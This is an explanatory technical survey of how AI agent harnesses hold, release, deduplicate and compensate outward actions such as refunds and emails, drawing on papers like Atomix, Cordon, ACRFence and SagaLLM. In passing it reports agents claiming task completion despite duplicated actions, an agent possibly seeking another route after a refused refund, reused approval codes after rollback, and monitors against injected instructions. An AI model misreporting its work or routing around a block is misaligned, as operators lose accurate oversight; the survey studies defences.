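If detection latency is exponentially distributed, the chance that a hold catches an undetected error does not depend on how old the error is. With a mean latency of 30 minutes, a 10-minute hold catches 28% of the errors, a 30-minute hold 63% and a 2-hour hold 98%.

Each extra half hour catches 63% of the errors that would otherwise get through, so it catches fewer errors than the half hour before, while the harm from delaying correct emails keeps growing. Let *p* be the chance that an email is wrong, *H* the harm a wrong email does and *d* the loss from delaying an email by one minute. The expected loss per email is *pH*e^(−*h*/*L*) + *dh*. It is lowest at *h* = *L* ln(*pH*/(*dL*)), or with no hold if *pH* is less than *dL*.

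Suppose 2% of the shop's emails are wrong, a wrong email costs the shop £50, and a minute's delay costs 1p. Then *pH* is £1, *dL* is 30p, and the best hold is 30 × ln 3.33 ≈ 36 minutes, which is long enough to catch 70% of the wrong emails. If a wrong email cost ten times as much, the best hold would be only 69 minutes longer.

A delay may catch much less than this if the held actions are what would have revealed the error. If the price agent's 72 refunds and emails were spread evenly over the 18 minutes, a 10-minute hold would stop the last 40, provided the operator still learned of the error at the same time. But the operator learned of it from a customer's reply to an email, and the hold delays both the email and the reply by ten minutes. By then the harness has released the same 72 actions as without the hold, unless somebody noticed the wrong prices in another way. If the harness holds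 all the emails until the end of the task, no customer can reply before then.

A person or a program therefore has to examine the held actions. Alternatively, the harness could release five of the 60 emails immediately and hold the other 55 for a day, so that few customers see the error but those who do can report it.

A check at release that found 59% of errors would stop as many wrong emails as a 27-minute hold, and it wouldn't have to wait for a customer. Any false alarms would also stop correct emails.

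### When the agent needs the reply

Delay does the most damage when the agent can't continue without an answer. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by what the agent needs back. The paper's monitor, which sits at the edge of the agent's sandbox, was designed to defend against malicious instructions hidden in the text an agent reads, but the same distinctions apply whenever actions are held back.

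If the agent changes a file, Kairos can apply the change to a copy that only the agent sees. If the agent sends a request whose reply only reports success, Kairos can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in result so it can continue. If the agent needs the actual reply, for example because it is fetching a document, the agent has to wait while Kairos decides whether to send the request.

The price agent can keep working without knowing whether its 60 emails have been sent. But if it emailed the supplier to ask which currency the list uses, it would need the answer before calculating any prices. A blanket two-hour hold on outgoing email would delay the one message that could have prevented the error.

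Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give negotiation as an example of a task in which a system can't hold back every action. An agent bargaining for a user has to send an offer to learn how the other side reacts. Holding each offer for two hours also adds ten hours to a five-round negotiation. A 10-minute hold adds 50 minutes, but each hold then catches only 28% of errors.

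A correct action can also become wrong while it waits. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads that a saved copy of some data has passed validation and is ready for use. If the copy later fails validation, its version number changes and using it is no longer safe. A routine audit update also changes the version number, but the copy is still safe to use. A check that only compares version numbers stops the agent in both cases.

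Approvals can go out of date in the same way. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a company approves an agent's update to an invoice and then puts the vendor on a blocklist. The harness therefore has to check a held action at release, even if the action passed an earlier check.

### How Atomix decides when to release

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and releases the agent's actions in groups called transactions. A transaction usually covers one phase of work, in which the agent reads some data, makes a plan and acts on it.

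For each tool, a developer writes an adapter of about 17 lines. It identifies the resources a call touches and assigns the call an effect class, which determines when the tool runs.

| Effect class | Example | When the tool runs | What the agent receives | If the transaction fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel booking | Immediately | The tool's real result | Atomix runs a compensating action, if there is one |
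| Bufferable | Writing a local file | On release | A notice that the change is staged | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Email or bank transfer | On release | A notice that the call is queued | Atomix discards the call |

While the agent works, Atomix records which version of each resource the agent has read and which effects it has requested. When every call in the transaction has returned or been cancelled, the program that runs the agent seals the transaction, declaring that it will add nothing more. If a call tries to add something after that, Atomix aborts the transaction. Without the seal, Atomix could release some emails before a later step failed.

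Next, Atomix waits until all earlier work on the same resources has finished. It numbers transactions in order and keeps a counter, called a frontier, for each resource. Suppose transactions 7 and 9 both involve the price of the same lamp. Transaction 9 may settle only when the lamp's frontier has reached 9, which can't happen until transaction 7 has finished. If transaction 7 changed the price after transaction 9 had read it, Atomix aborts transaction 9 and retries it with the new price. Transactions that involve only other products don't have to wait.

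Finally, if the developer has written a check, which Mohammadi and colleagues call a pre-commit hook, Atomix runs it. If the check passes, Atomix releases the held calls and treats the reversible actions as final. If it fails, Atomix discards the held calls and compensates for the reversible actions.

Atomix releases irreversible calls one after another. If the mail server fails after sending 20 of 60 emails and retries don't help, Atomix stops and records which ones went out. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software layered on top of the tools can prevent such partial releases, because releasing several calls as a single unit would require the outside services to cooperate.

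The price agent's transaction would pass all of Atomix's built-in conditions because its calls have returned, nobody else is working on the same products, and the supplier's list has not changed since the agent read it. Atomix would release the emails with the wrong prices unless the developer had written a check of the costs.

Atomix normally classifies a database write as reversible and carries it out immediately. The new prices would therefore appear in the shop while the emails were still waiting, and customers could order at those prices. To prevent the nine orders, the developer would have to declare the price changes bufferable, so that the shop kept showing the old prices until release.

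### What the Atomix experiments measured

In their main experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 carry out 30 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, from the benchmark τ-bench. Their software made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%. Some calls failed before the tool ran, and others after the tool had acted but before it replied. The remaining faults were timeouts, duplicate deliveries and failed compensations. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent finished the task and left no stray changes, duplicate effects or unresolved compensations.

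With Atomix, 57% of runs (17 of 30) were clean successes, compared with 0 to 7% for six alternatives, including compensation alone and no protection at all. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work succeeded in 53% of runs (16 of 30), just one fewer than Atomix. In a larger comparison, with 114 runs per method and a 10% fault rate, Atomix reached 58.8% and checkpoint replay 53.5%, but the difference is also within the range of chance.

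The methods differed more in a test of emails that should not go out. The transaction had to fail in 500 trials, 100 for each of five reasons: a tool failed, a tool timed out, the data went out of date, a check vetoed the transaction, or the agent chose a different plan from several it had tried in parallel. Atomix released none of these emails, and it released all 500 in a matching set of valid ones. Checkpoint replay released 200 of the 500 invalid emails because it repeated calls after failures, and compensation released 400. Two older ways of holding output also released none, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code for the email tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

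These results show that Atomix holds back an email once something has signalled that the transaction should fail. In the price agent's case, nothing signals this until the customer's question at step 40. The injected faults were all tool failures, and none was a plausible wrong result like the supplier's misread currency.

Mohammadi and colleagues leave it to the optional check to catch transactions whose content is wrong. In a test of 22 attempts to settle such transactions, Atomix settled all 22 without the check and none with a suitable one. Atomix therefore gives a developer a good place to check the price agent's costs, but someone still has to think of that check and write it.

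The labels also have to be right. When the email tool had the wrong effect class, Atomix released 300 of the 500 invalid emails. In a separate test with 200 trials per kind of mistake, wrong effect classes let 17 irreversible actions through, and adapters that named too few resources caused 66 conflicts between transactions. Naming too many resources only made transactions wait unnecessarily, so it is the safer choice when a developer is unsure.

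### Cordon's conditions for release

Atomix usually releases actions after each phase of work. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead treats an entire task as one transaction. It makes the agent's file changes in a private copy and puts the agent's outward actions in an outbox. Each outbox entry records the action's destination and content, the earlier results it came from, and whether the agent has permission for it.

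Cordon releases a transaction's outward actions only if the transaction is valid, all of those actions are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still restore the files. The last condition resembles the classical rule for crashes. To be valid, the transaction must fit the user's current intention, the agent's current permissions and the operator's policy. These can change during a task, so an approval from an hour earlier may no longer be enough.

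Holding the whole task lets Cordon check how the steps fit together. In one example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message for a group chat. Each step looks reasonable on its own. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, so it can block the message even if the key has been reworded.

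Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 tasks that led an agent into a harmful action. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences, such as filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 in time, noticed five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers built the tasks around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, including leaked secrets and mass deletions, so the result gives little evidence of how Cordon would handle mistakes for which nobody has written a rule.

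A misread currency breaks none of Cordon's rules about secrets or permissions. But Cordon also stopped tasks that would have made too many changes, such as a clean-up command that would have deleted too many files. A shop could set a similar limit on refunds or price cuts per task. The 300 price cuts would then exceed the limit and wait for a person to review them, even if nobody had foreseen a currency mistake. A limit like this also stops some legitimate work, such as a seasonal sale.

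The 45 tasks took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when it asked for approval of risky actions and received it. When it rejected risky actions, the tasks took 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped earlier. On small sets of ordinary tasks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it. These tasks were short, and the delay grows with task length. If Cordon held the price agent's emails until the end of a four-hour task, the first customer would wait almost four hours. An agent that runs continuously never reaches the end of a task, so someone has to divide its work into transactions.

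Neither system can hold an action that bypasses it. Atomix controls only calls that go through its adapters. Cordon blocks tools that cannot describe their effects, or records that they crossed its boundary. Trofimov and Novikov checked the stated designs of several such systems against a list of eight ways actions in the outside world go wrong. One is premature externalisation, in which an action that may have to be withdrawn takes effect too early, as when a job offer goes out before the employer has approved it. By their reading, Atomix aims to prevent this and Cordon prevents it in part.

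### What a "queued" reply does to later reasoning

When Atomix holds an email, it returns a message to the agent that the call is queued, but the mail service has received nothing. The agent may well take "queued" to mean that the service has accepted the email and will deliver it soon, although Atomix may still discard it. The agent then has a plausible but false statement in its context, much like the wrong values in Kraishan's experiment.

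The price agent might note in 60 customer records that it has told the customer about the new price. If the harness later summarizes the context to shorten it, the summary may list the queued emails as sent. If Atomix then aborts the transaction, it discards the emails, but the 60 notes stay wrong unless the database changes belong to the same transaction. The agent might also wait for replies to emails that nobody has received.

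Atomix tells the agent whether the transaction settled or failed, so the agent can correct its assumptions. But the report may come many steps later, after the agent has acted on them. Mohammadi and colleagues measured the final state of each task and the emails that were sent, so their results don't show how often a "queued" notice misleads an agent.

A stand-in reply is more dangerous when a tool normally returns information. A payment service might answer a refund request with a reference number, which the agent might then email to the customer. If the harness made up a number to keep the agent going, it would add an error of its own. It should hold the refund and either make the agent wait or let it do only work that doesn't need the number.

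*MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that treats an agent's new beliefs as tentative until the agent commits them, and blocks irreversible calls while relevant beliefs are still tentative. In its example, an agent can't issue a refund until it has settled whether the customer is eligible. The system refuses the call and gives the reason instead of returning a stand-in reply, so the agent knows the refund has not happened and can settle the question and try again. But the agent can't treat the refund as done and move on, and a refusal may lead it to look for another way to send the money.

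A harness could also tell the agent that an action is on hold, for example that an email has not been sent and will be either sent or cancelled at 3 p.m. The agent could then do other work, but it would have to remember over many steps that the customer doesn't know about the new price, and a summary could drop that detail. It would be safer for the harness to write "customer informed" in the record when it releases the email, and to stop the agent from writing it earlier.

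## Resuming after a rollback without repeating actions

A restored agent has no record of what it did in the outside world after the checkpoint, so it may repeat those actions. In *Safe to Resume?*, for example, a LangGraph agent made the same payment twice.

### A refund issued twice

Suppose the supplier really had cut the cost of one lamp, and a customer who paid £60 last week was due £6 back. The price agent used the wrong currency, calculated a refund of £15, and sent it at step 12. At step 40 the operator restores the checkpoint from after step 3 and tells the agent the right currency. The agent reaches the same customer, correctly calculates £6, and sends it. The customer has now received £21. The agent should have sent nothing this time, because the first refund was already £9 too much.

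The payment service may not block a repeated refund. According to *Create a refund*, from the payment company Stripe, a shop can refund a charge in several parts until it has returned the whole amount. Stripe would reject a second full refund of the lamp, but it would accept a partial refund of £6 after one of £15.

The simplest remedy is an action log, a record of everything the agent has done in the outside world. The harness writes one entry just before it sends a request and another when the reply arrives. If it wrote only the second, a crash before the reply arrived would leave no record of the refund. After a rollback, the harness checks the log before each outward action and finds the £15 refund. The log has to be stored outside the recovery boundary, because if it were a table in the price database, restoring the database would delete it.

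The harness can also query the payment service for refunds the customer has received. This would reveal a refund that staff had made by hand, which the agent's log would not contain. The harness should search by order, because searching for a £6 refund would find nothing.

A framework's checkpoints do not replace the log. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks and found that no two treated completed work the same way after a restart. LangGraph skipped completed work after a pause for human input but repeated some of it after a forced shutdown. According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes without repeating completed work, but the version Khan tested repeated completed methods and their external effects.

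### How idempotency keys work

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver carries out the request only once. Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns the same result for any repeat, even if that result was an error. Stripe rejects a request that reuses a key with different contents, such as a different amount.

The protection depends on how the harness chooses the key. The table shows what Stripe would do after the first refund of £15, if it still has the original key.

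| Key | Agent asks for £15 again | Agent asks for £6 |
|---|---|---|
| New random key for every request | Pays another £15 | Pays another £6 |
| Calculated from the request's contents | Returns the first result | Pays another £6 |
| Order number plus reason for the refund | Returns the first result | Returns an error and pays nothing |

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a key calculated from the agent's identity and the action's type, contents and time period. This works for an immediate retry. After the operator corrects the currency, the amount is different, so the key no longer matches. Even an identical refund would get a new key if the rollback came in a later period. A key made from the order number and the reason for the refund avoids both problems, but a developer has to decide what counts as the same refund. For instance,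 a second refund on the same order for a scratched lampshade needs a different reason.

Keys also expire. Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old and then treats a repeat as a new request. Lead Bank, an American bank, keeps keys for 48 hours. If the price agent finished on a Friday evening and the operator rolled it back on Monday, neither receiver would recognise the repeated refund. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened to the original request. For errors found days later, the action log is more useful than the key because the shop decides how long to keep the log.

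### Requests that change after a restore

A conventional program that restarts from saved data usually sends the same request again, but a restored model writes a new one and may word an email differently or calculate a different amount. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ACRFence* that existing protections against duplicates fail for agents because they assume the repeated request will be identical.

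Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that transfers $500 with a random reference. Another service then returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent, and the framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent sends the transfer again with a new reference, the bank finds no match, and the recipient gets $1,000 in total. They tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten without a restore did.

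The experiment shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but a conventional program that drew a new random reference after each restart would also have paid twice. Its developer would fix this by saving the reference where the restore could not remove it. An agent's developer can do much the same by having the harness, rather than the model, choose the key. A changed amount or recipient is harder to handle, because the harness must then decide whether two different requests are the same action.

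ACRFence is a proposed way to make that decision. It sits between the agent and its tools and logs each irreversible call with its inputs. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and checks those that reflect the agent's intention, such as the amount and recipient. If the call matches, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without running the tool. If it differs, ACRFence blocks it, shows the earlier entry, and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch of the work.

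With the lamp, ACRFence should block the £6 refund and show the £15 one. If the agent or the operator then declares a new branch without working out what the customer is owed, the £6 refund still goes out. Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the model that does the comparing can make mistakes. Emails would be difficult to compare, because two differently worded messages may say the same thing and two nearly identical ones may quote different prices.

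They also list reports of problems with tool side effects in 12 agent frameworks, including emails that CrewAI resent and repeated charges in the automation tool n8n. The reports suggest that repeated actions are common, but some have causes other than rollback, such as a service delivering the same notification twice.

### Approvals that come back to life

A rollback can also restore permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use code. The agent deletes the data, and the operator then rolls the agent back to its state just after the approval. The agent has the code again and no memory of using it. If the deletion service checks only that the code is genuine, the agent can use it to delete another customer's data. Zheng and colleagues found that a simulated service of this kind accepted the reused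 code in both trials. A service that kept its own list of used codes rejected every attempt.

The list of used codes must be stored outside anything the operator restores. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing passwords and access codes, in which a single-use code reappeared after someone restored Vault's database.

An approved action can also be repeated without a rollback. Khan had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph run at once, each with the same approval. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared store before it runs anything, so only the first can continue.

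After a rollback, the same approval may arrive a second time, either because the network repeated a message or because the operator wants to try the step again. The software should ignore a network repeat but run the step again for the operator. Khan proves that no software can handle both cases correctly if the messages are identical. A request to resume therefore needs a marker, such as the number of the new attempt, that distinguishes a deliberate retry from an accidental repeat.

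### When a call times out

If the harness sent a refund request and never received a reply, the action log doesn't show whether the refund went through. The payment service may have paid it, may never have received the request, or may still be working on it. If the agent repeats the request, it may pay the customer twice, and if it does not, the customer may get nothing.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for payments, email and other tasks. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still under way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing, and sent the request again before the first one took effect.

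Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Suppose an agent repeats a request if it has seen no effect after ten minutes. If the first request takes effect after eleven minutes, the agent has duplicated it. Any longer wait can fail the same way unless the service guarantees a maximum delay. When Li fixed the delay at 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes.

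Keys worked much better. When every service accepted them, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, and agents used the keys without extra help from the harness. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated with the original key was duplicated. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second, for example by adding "retry1" to it. Keys also protect against duplicates when the network delivers one request twice, which the agent cannot detect because it receives an ordinary success message.

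Automatic retries by the harness reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the harness repeated requests before the model had received any sign that something had gone wrong. The agents' final reports were little help in finding duplicates, since in the main experiment the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs that contained them.

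A repeated request can be harmless by luck, if the first one never arrived. *RetryBench* (2026) therefore scores separately whether the agent had good reason to retry and whether a duplicate occurred.

### Evidence-guided recovery

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding what to do next. Its controller keeps a list of every state the outside world might be in. It uses as evidence the approved task, the requests and replies so far, and each service's guarantees, such as how long a key lasts, how soon a query shows a change, and how long a request can remain under way. An error message doesn't prove that nothing happened, and neither does an empty search result while an earlier request may still take effect.

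The controller can query a service, send a request, wait, compensate for an earlier action, or hand the task to a person. It may take an action only if this would cause no new violation, such as a duplicate payment, in any state it has not ruled out, however unlikely that state is. A planner looks several moves ahead for the permitted action most likely to lead to a provably complete task, then considers partial progress and cost. After each reply, the controller rules out the states that the reply contradicts. It declares the task complete only if the goal holds in every remaining state and no request still under way could undo it.

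Suppose the £6 refund is the first one, and the call times out. The refund could be unpaid, paid or under way. Sending the request again without an idempotency key would pay twice if the refund is already paid or under way, so the controller rules that out. Repeating the request with a valid key is safe in all three states. If the service takes no keys but guarantees to finish every request within five minutes, the controller can wait five minutes and then query the refund's status. Provided the query shows changes immediately, the result leaves only one possible state.

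Zhu and colleagues first tested the planner on 37 simulated cases. It completed 28, but so did three simpler methods that used the same safety check, including one that followed fixed rules about checking and waiting. None of the four methods introduced a new violation. The planner incurred 188 units of simulated fees, compared with 192 for one set of fixed rules, but took 9.5 seconds in total to choose its actions, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules.

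Two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, then attempted 29 cases each under two conditions. In both, the models saw the evidence and the possible actions, and the safety check vetted every proposal. In one, they also saw the planner's recommended next action. The models completed 30 of 58 cases with the recommendation and 9 without it (p = 0.0078). The check blocked 123 unsafe proposals with the recommendation and 317 without it.

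The result shows that advice helps a small model, but not that the advice has to come from a planner. Simple rules had done equally well on their own, and Zhu and colleagues did not test giving the model advice from those rules. They also developed the system on the same types of case they used to test it. The controller's biggest advantage was a complete list of possible outcomes, including how each future attempt might turn out. No real payment service provides such a list. If the list omits what happened, the safety check no longer protects the customer.

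### Services with neither keys nor queries

Many outside services may offer neither keys nor a reliable way to check what happened. In Li's simulation, only two of the 11 kinds of request that could create duplicates accepted a key. Li chose this proportion without surveying real services, but considers it generous compared with many of them. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), still a draft, proposes a common way of sending keys over the web, but a service that adopted it would still have to recognise repeats.

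The objection is less serious for errors found late than for timeouts. By step 40 the payment service had confirmed the price agent's 12 refunds, so the action log lists them whether or not the service accepts keys. Only requests without a recorded reply remain uncertain, and they are unlikely to still be in progress if the rollback happens days later. Some requests need no protection against being repeated. For example, setting a lamp's price to £54 twice has the same effect as setting it once, as long as nobody has changed it in between.

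The objection holds for a payment that did time out. Zhu and colleagues included three cases in which the controller could not query the service, and their methods completed none of them. The controller can only stop and ask a person, who may be able to phone the payment company or wait for a bank statement.

Asking a person may even be safer than using an unreliable query. Li's tests included runs where a fault might have hidden a completed action. When the strongest models had no way to check, they asked a simulated operator in 87% of these runs and duplicated the action in 13%. When they could check, they trusted the result and duplicated the action in about 30%. The simulated operator always knew the answer after 15 minutes, but a real one may not.

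The harness should enforce the stop for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, because the models may not be more careful with them. After an uncertain result, Li's agents repeated irreversible actions, such as sending emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs. They did the same with reversible actions in 6.3% of runs, and the difference could be due to chance.

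## Compensating actions and sagas

The action log stops a restored price agent from sending the same refunds and emails again, but the operator needs compensating actions for the ones customers have already received. In the 1980s, database researchers worked out how to organise such actions for long tasks that fail partway. An error found late is harder to deal with because the task has usually finished by then.

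### Steps and their compensations

A database normally locks the data a transaction uses, and hides its changes from other users, until the transaction is complete. If a transaction takes hours, shorter ones that need the same data have to wait. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, with other users' transactions running in between. They called a transaction that can be split this way a saga.

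The steps of a saga are *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and each takes effect as soon as it finishes. Every step except the last has a compensating transaction, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ₋₁. For example, a shop might sell a lamp in three steps: it reserves the lamp, charges the customer's card and books a courier. If no courier is available, the software runs *C*₂, which refunds the card, and then *C*₁, which returns the lamp to stock. The last step needs no compensation, because once it succeeds the saga is complete.

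A saga guarantees that the software either completes steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, or completes the first *j* steps and then runs the compensating actions *C*ⱼ back to *C*₁. Reverse order matters when a later step relies on an earlier one, but it is well defined only if the steps ran one at a time. Agents that send several requests at once do not ensure this, so *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) models an agent system that waits for each outside call to finish before sending the next.

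A saga shortens waits but lets other people see and use its unfinished work. While the lamp is reserved, a second customer may find it sold out and buy one elsewhere. *C*₁ puts the lamp back in stock but cannot undo that customer's purchase.

### When a compensation restores the original state

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) explains why restoring the old values may not be enough to undo a database transaction. If another transaction has already read the new values, the database has to undo that transaction too, then any that read its results, and so on. Databases usually prevent this by letting transactions read only completed work and by treating completed work as permanent.

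That leaves no remedy for a transaction that Korth and colleagues call "committed erroneously". The system had no reason to reject it, and someone discovered only later, from information outside the system, that it was a mistake. The price agent's refunds are an example.

A compensating transaction removes the effects of a mistaken transaction and leaves the later transactions that relied on it in place. Korth and colleagues require only that the result be consistent, so it may differ from the state that would have existed if the mistaken transaction had never run. They measure the difference by comparing the result with a hypothetical run of the later transactions alone.

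Compensation can leave the same state as if the mistaken transaction had never run. Let *T* be that transaction, *D* everything that others did afterwards and *C* the compensation. Suppose that running *C* straight after *T* would restore the original state, and that *D* and *C* commute, meaning they give the same result in either order. Then *T*, *D*, *C* has the same result as *T*, *C*, *D*, which has the same result as *D* alone.

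Suppose the price agent cut the price of a desk from £100 to £80, and staff then did one of three things before anyone found the error. The table compares three possible compensations.

| What staff did | Price now | Price without the agent's cut | Set to £100 | Multiply by 1.25 | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £80 | £100 | £100 | £100 | £80 |
| Took 10% off | £72 | £90 | £100 | £90 | £72 |
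| Set it to £75 to match a rival | £75 | £75 | £100 | £93.75 | £75 |

Multiplying by 1.25 commutes with a 10% discount, so it gives the right price in the second row. It doesn't commute with setting a fixed price, and in the third row the operator should do nothing. No single rule is right in all three cases, so the compensation has to account for later changes by others.

Others may also have made different choices because of the error. Suppose the shop's website automatically puts everything under £90 on its sale page. Restoring the desk's price leaves the desk on the sale page, where it would not have appeared at £100. For this reason Korth and colleagues model transactions as programs whose steps depend on the data they read, not as fixed lists of changes.

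Korth and colleagues give one of many definitions of good compensation. Colombo and Pace (2013) surveyed the field more than two decades later in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* and found no accepted standard theory. In practice, a developer has to decide what counts as adequate compensation for each kind of action.

### What compensation does for the price agent

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) have a person grade each of an agent's tools by how well its effect can be reversed. The best grade is for actions with an exact inverse, the next is for actions whose inverse works only under a stated condition, and the one after that is for actions whose compensation involves a loss, such as a cancellation fee. The lowest grades are for actions that use something up for good or send something outside the system. For the price agent, the scheme gives roughly these grades.

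| Action | Compensating action | Grade | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 price changes | Set the old price again | Inverse, if nobody has changed the price since | Nothing in the price list |
| 12 refunds | Ask for the money back | Compensation with a loss | A request that customers may resent or refuse |
| 60 emails | Send a correction | Irreversible | Both emails |

The old prices can be restored, except where staff have since changed them. The refunds can be compensated for only approximately. If a customer returns the money, the balances are right again, but the customer has had to make a payment because of the shop's mistake.

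The correction emails have new effects. They tell some customers who never read the first email about a mistake that had not affected them. The operator might reasonably write only to customers who opened the first email, if the shop can tell, or who have ordered since.

*POLAR* scores a sequence of actions by its least reversible step, so the 60 emails would give the whole task a score of zero. This measure is sensible for deciding whether to let an agent start, but it is too pessimistic after an error, because the operator can still restore the 300 prices.

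### Planning compensations ahead or rebuilding them from a log

Developers can write the compensations for a classical saga beforehand because its steps are fixed, but an agent has no fixed list of steps. Two agent systems deal with this problem in opposite ways.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses language models to plan before it creates a saga. In its main example, a user wants to travel from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and back. The models propose itineraries until the user accepts one, and the system then turns it into a saga of five bookings: a flight, a hotel, a train, another hotel and the flight home. Each booking has a matching cancellation.

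SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on which, and under what condition, as a directed graph. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system uses the graph to find the other bookings affected, cancels them, and replans that part of the trip. A strict saga would cancel every booking back to the first flight.

In SagaLLM, separate validation agents check each step. Some check a single agent's output, for example whether the total is still within the budget, and others check that agents' outputs are consistent, for example that the hotel dates match the flights. A serious validation failure triggers compensation, so SagaLLM can respond to an error that produces no error message, provided a validation agent notices it. The validators have small contexts, under 1,000 tokens (word fragments) in one experiment, so that they don't lose track of the constraints.

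The experiments were case studies of four scheduling problems and reported no success rates. In one, several friends had to reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and at 1 p.m. a road accident tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded with a plan in which a driver set off for the airport at about 1 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Chang and Geng's system keeps a permanent record of completed actions to prevent this kind of rewriting, and recalculates only what is still to come. If a driver is 10 minutes into a 40-minute journey when the delay starts, the new journey time is 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes. None of these problems involved a real booking or payment, so the experiments didn't test whether the compensations work.

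*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works without a plan. RAC sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the cause looks temporary, and then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it uses the log to work out how the actions depended on each other, and compensates for all the actions, handling each one before those it depended on. It then adds a summary of these events to the agent's context so that the agent can continue from a clean state.

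To undo a tool call, RAC must identify the tool that reverses it and the inputs that tool takes. Canceling a flight, for instance, requires the confirmation number that the booking returned. RAC first checks the settings that the agent's developer wrote. If they don't cover the call, it looks for a note in the tool's own description, which the tool's developer writes once for all agents that use the tool. If there is no note either, it queries a language model.

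Perera and colleagues criticise SagaLLM for relying on a model to write the code that carries out the plan and to find each compensation and its inputs, because the model can make something up at any of these points. They also found that its planning used a lot of time and tokens. On a version of the wedding problem, SagaLLM took 646 seconds and 250,000 tokens, while RAC took 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens. Both succeeded in all three runs.

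The difference in success was largest when the task description didn't mention the failures that occurred. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| What went wrong | Agent alone | Agent with instructions on recovery | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines broke down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines broke down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings failed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

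The last problem tests compensation most directly, because the agent had to cancel the first two bookings. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every method, including RAC, failed all three runs.

The comparison used only three runs per problem, which is very few, and it tested a repaired version of SagaLLM. The published code didn't run, so Perera and colleagues fixed it by following the original paper's description. They have published their version so that others can check it.

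### Allowing only actions that can be undone

Both systems try to compensate for whatever the agent has done. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts what the agent may do. Its agents repair faults in cloud services, where a bad repair can turn a small fault into a large one. If a command would change something and can't be undone, the system refuses it or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

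The repair agent works in transactions of at most 20 commands. Before each transaction, it records the state of the service. As it works, it puts each action on a stack with the previous state of whatever that action changed. At the end, the system calculates how bad the service's condition is,

*μ* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*,

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service promises, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the *w*s are weights. If *μ* is no higher than before, the transaction stands. Otherwise an undo agent takes the actions off the stack one by one, latest first, and restores each previous state. It does this mechanically, without asking a model what to do.

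The rule lets a repair make things worse temporarily. In one example, an agent stops a faulty program, installs a new version and restarts it. *μ* goes from 15 to 22 and then to 11, so the change stands. If the new version is also bad, *μ* goes from 15 to 24 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. Since each transaction either ends with *μ* no higher than it began or is undone, *μ* never ends a transaction higher than at the start of the incident.

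Chen and colleagues tested this on 13 simulated faults with GPT-4o. The agents solved two faults with a single attempt. They solved three when they could retry from whatever state the failed attempt had left, and nine when the system undid each failed attempt first. The failed repairs had evidently left the service harder to fix.

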